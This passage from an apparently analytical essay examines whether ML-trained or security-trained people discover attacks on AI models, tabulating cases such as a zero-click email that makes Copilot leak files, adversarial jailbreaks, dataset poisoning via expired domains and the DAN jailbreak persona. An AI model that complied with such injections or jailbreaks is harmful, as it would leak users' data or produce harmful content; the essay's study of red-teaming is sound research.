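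| 2024 | Graphics chips leak one user's data to another | Surrounding software | Neither: Sorensen; GPU programming | Program on the same machine | Proving |
| 2024 | Packet sizes reveal encrypted chats | Surrounding software | Unknown: Weiss and colleagues | Network traffic | Carrying out |
| 2025 | Email makes Copilot leak files without a click | Surrounding software | Both: Ravia and colleagues; vulnerability research and AI research | Final output | None |
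| 2019 | Text from a game makes malware pass as harmless | No class | Security: Ashkenazy and Zini | Whole product, with weights and scores | None |
| 2023 | Some rare tokens make GPT models misbehave | No class | Unknown: Rumbelow and Watkins | Weights of open models | Unclear |

The 2018 row describes the only computed attack that required knowledge of the model's internals even to notice the vulnerability. The defences seemed to work because they had made the gradients useless to existing attacks, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had to recognise this before they could build attacks that worked. The LeftoverLocals row lists knowledge of the model only under "proving" because Sorensen's team needed it only to show that an eavesdropper could rebuild a chat. The packet-size row is marked "carrying out" because it covers turning the lengths back into text, not just showing that they leak information.

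### Counts

Twelve rows have the code "both". The table below counts them first as ML and then as security.

| Group | Discoveries | ML to security, "both" counted as ML | ML to security, "both" counted as security | Neither | Unknown | Knowledge needed to notice or carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed attacks | 4 | 4 to 0 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Training data extraction | 4 | 2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
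| Model stealing | 4 | 3 to 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Backdoors | 4 | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 4 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hand-written prompt injections | 4 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surrounding software | 4 | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No class | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 to 2021 | 9 | 5 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 11 | 7 to 0 | 2 to 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
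| 2024 to 2026 | 10 | 3 to 1 | 0 to 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 30 | 15 to 2 | 3 to 14 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

ML-trained people lead the first count by 15 to 2, and security-trained people lead the second by 14 to 3. The two counts have different leaders in every period and in six of the seven classes. The ten rows where the finder's training is unknown could narrow the first lead to 15 to 12 if all ten finders were security-trained, or the second to 14 to 13 if all ten were ML-trained. So these discoveries can't support any claim that one profession has found more than the other.

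Carlini accounts for eight of the twelve "both" rows. Without his papers, 22 discoveries remain, of which three are classed as ML, two as security, four as both, three as neither and ten as unknown. That is too few documented finders for a comparison, however the "both" rows are counted.

However the mixed rows are counted, people with documented training in neither field appear only among those who found jailbreaks and software flaws. There are only three of them, but their backgrounds are well documented, and the two who found jailbreaks had the same access as any member of the public.

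Ten of the thirty discoveries required knowledge of the model's internals to notice or carry out. For six of these, at least one finder's training is documented, and all six teams included someone who worked in machine learning. That fits the idea that finding such flaws takes machine-learning knowledge. However, Carlini was on five of the six teams and the sixth was Mądry's, so the pattern mostly reflects one person's career.

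None of the eight jailbreaks and prompt injections needed knowledge of internals, while nine of the sixteen computed attacks, extractions, thefts and backdoors did. Part of this contrast is circular, because nobody would call an attack hand-written if it required gradients, and computed attacks are defined by their use of search or optimisation. Extraction, model stealing and backdoors give fairer evidence, because those classes are defined by what the attacker gets or plants, whatever the method. Six of those twelve needed the knowledge, which is a more modest result than the full contrast suggests. The finder's training was a poor guide to which discoveries needed it. Carlini, who could attack a network as a cryptographer attacks a cipher, also bought expired domains that popular image datasets still pointed to. That gave him control of 0.01% of each dataset, and he calls the attack trivial.

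The share of discoveries that needed knowledge of internals fell from six of nine in 2017 to 2021 to two of eleven in the second period and two of ten in the third. The simplest explanation is that chatbots and instruction-following models arrived in the second period and made hand-written attacks possible. Without the two classes of hand-written attack, the share still falls, from six of nine to two of five and then two of eight, but the numbers are small. If the period made no difference, a gap at least this large between the first period and the later two would appear about one time in nine. The sample also isn't random, since it deliberately includes some recent cases that were striking because outsiders found them.

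### Who publishes

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) give better numbers on who publishes, though for a narrower kind of work, in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They studied people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts for provoking harmful replies. They searched Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their software, and found 107 relevant datasets and code repositories.

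| Origin | Datasets and repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academia alone | 39 | 36% |
| Academia and industry together | 34 | 32% |
| Industry alone | 19 | 18% |
| Open-source communities | 15 | 14% |

Academics therefore had a part in 73 of the 107, or about two-thirds. Companies probably do far more testing than 19 datasets suggest, because they have the models, the staff and the reason to test, but less reason to publish. People in industry also seem less willing to be interviewed. The researchers invited 76 people, and 3 of the 16 who worked in industry agreed, compared with 19 of the other 60.

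All 22 people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had a computer science background, and 15 were doctoral students. The 28 people interviewed by Inie and colleagues included an artist, a game designer and a farm worker. The field may have become professional between the winter of ChatGPT's release and 2026, but the two groups of researchers also recruited differently. Inie and colleagues began with people who were prominent in online discussions. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues began with published datasets, ranked them by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited people from the top of the ranking down. Someone who posted prompts on Reddit but never uploaded a dataset could therefore appear only in the study by Inie and colleagues.

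The 2026 study also left out projects on security exploits, code generation and images, so its interviews can't show how many people find flaws in the software around a model. Its 107 entries aren't a count of discoveries, because a dataset can contain hundreds of prompts without a single new kind of attack, and many of the interviewees reused other people's prompts.

Twenty of the 22 interviewees treated red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts, and judged their work by how many attacks succeeded and how varied they were. The other two treated it as a classification problem, like detecting hate speech. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the interviewees' training. They link the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and the classification view to language processing. The interviewees' descriptions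 of their fields support this only partly. Just two named reinforcement learning, and three of the five who named language processing took the search view.

### What published discoveries leave out

Preamble's case shows how easily a discovery can go unrecorded. Preamble says it made its report to OpenAI public on 22 September 2022, 142 days after sending it. Cefalu wrote in a comment on Schneier on Security that he was releasing it because the flaw was in the news and people had begun to use it. Selvi credits Goodside with making the flaw public. If Goodside had posted nothing, Preamble might have kept quiet for longer, and another team in the same position might never have come forward.

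Commercial testers have probably found many more vulnerabilities that are not public. Gray Swan, whose founders include Kolter and Fredrikson from the 2023 suffix paper, claims in *Research-First AI Security* that over 23,000 testers on its platform discover new vulnerabilities daily. This is a sales claim, and "new" may mean only another wording of an old trick. Even if the figure is inflated, testers who work for paying customers far outnumber the people in the table. Their finds go to the customers, and no one outside can check what training the testers had.

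Academic papers are also sometimes credited with things that hobbyists knew first. According to Inie and colleagues, most early jailbreaks appeared on social media, a few superusers collected them, and only some reached academic papers. One of the 2026 interviewees took up the subject after seeing Reddit users share what they had got out of ChatGPT. Another saw people in an online community discussing how to "tame" a social chatbot, and the interviewee's team collected and studied the discussions. The resulting paper has named authors with computer science degrees, but the people who had the ideas are anonymous. The table credits Nasr, Carlini and colleagues with the repeated-word effect in ChatGPT, although a Reddit user had already posted a similar effect with a repeated letter.

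Credit is no clearer on Reddit itself, where several people contributed to DAN. The electrical engineering student who wrote DAN got the idea from a forum full of people making "evil" versions of ChatGPT, and other users soon wrote their own versions. David Blunk came up with DAN 3.0, and another user added a system of tokens that threatened the persona with death, Getahun reports.

Discoveries also depend on access. Academic researchers mostly have to test the leading commercial models through an interface, without weights or activations, and they can lose even that access. One of the 2026 interviewees said that OpenAI had banned their laboratory's account after flagging the harmful content that the research had to produce. A lack of discoveries that used a commercial model's weights therefore shows very little about outsiders' skill. The public record may also omit flaws that staff with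 full access found and fixed without telling anyone.

Training seems to influence where people look. Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that most people who attack language models prefer the language side, which leaves the mathematical side open to him. A machine-learning specialist in the 2026 study disliked rewriting prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". Someone with that view will find few jailbreaks by hand, even if they would be good at it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that many tests neglect the product around the model, and that most employees who do the testing know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics. Testers may therefore miss flaws that a lawyer or a speaker of a minority language would notice at once.

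The last gap is the hardest to fill, because almost nobody reports a search that failed. The number of discoveries that a group publishes is roughly

F = n × p × q

where n is the number of people searching, p the chance that each finds a flaw, and q the chance that a finder publishes. The table contains only F. Suppose 1,000 security testers each have a 2% chance of finding a flaw and publish 5% of what they find. They find 20 flaws and publish one. Suppose also that 50 machine-learning researchers each have a 10% chance and publish 80%. They find five and publish four. The published record then favours the researchers by four to one, although the testers found four times as many flaws. An individual researcher is still five times as likely to succeed as an individual tester, so a company that wanted to hire one person would be right to choose the researcher, and one that could invite a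 thousand testers would do better with them.

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured n or q for either group. Contests come closest to giving n and p, since they record everyone who enters. But a contest fixes the target and the goal in advance, so it can't show who would have thought to look for a flaw nobody had described.
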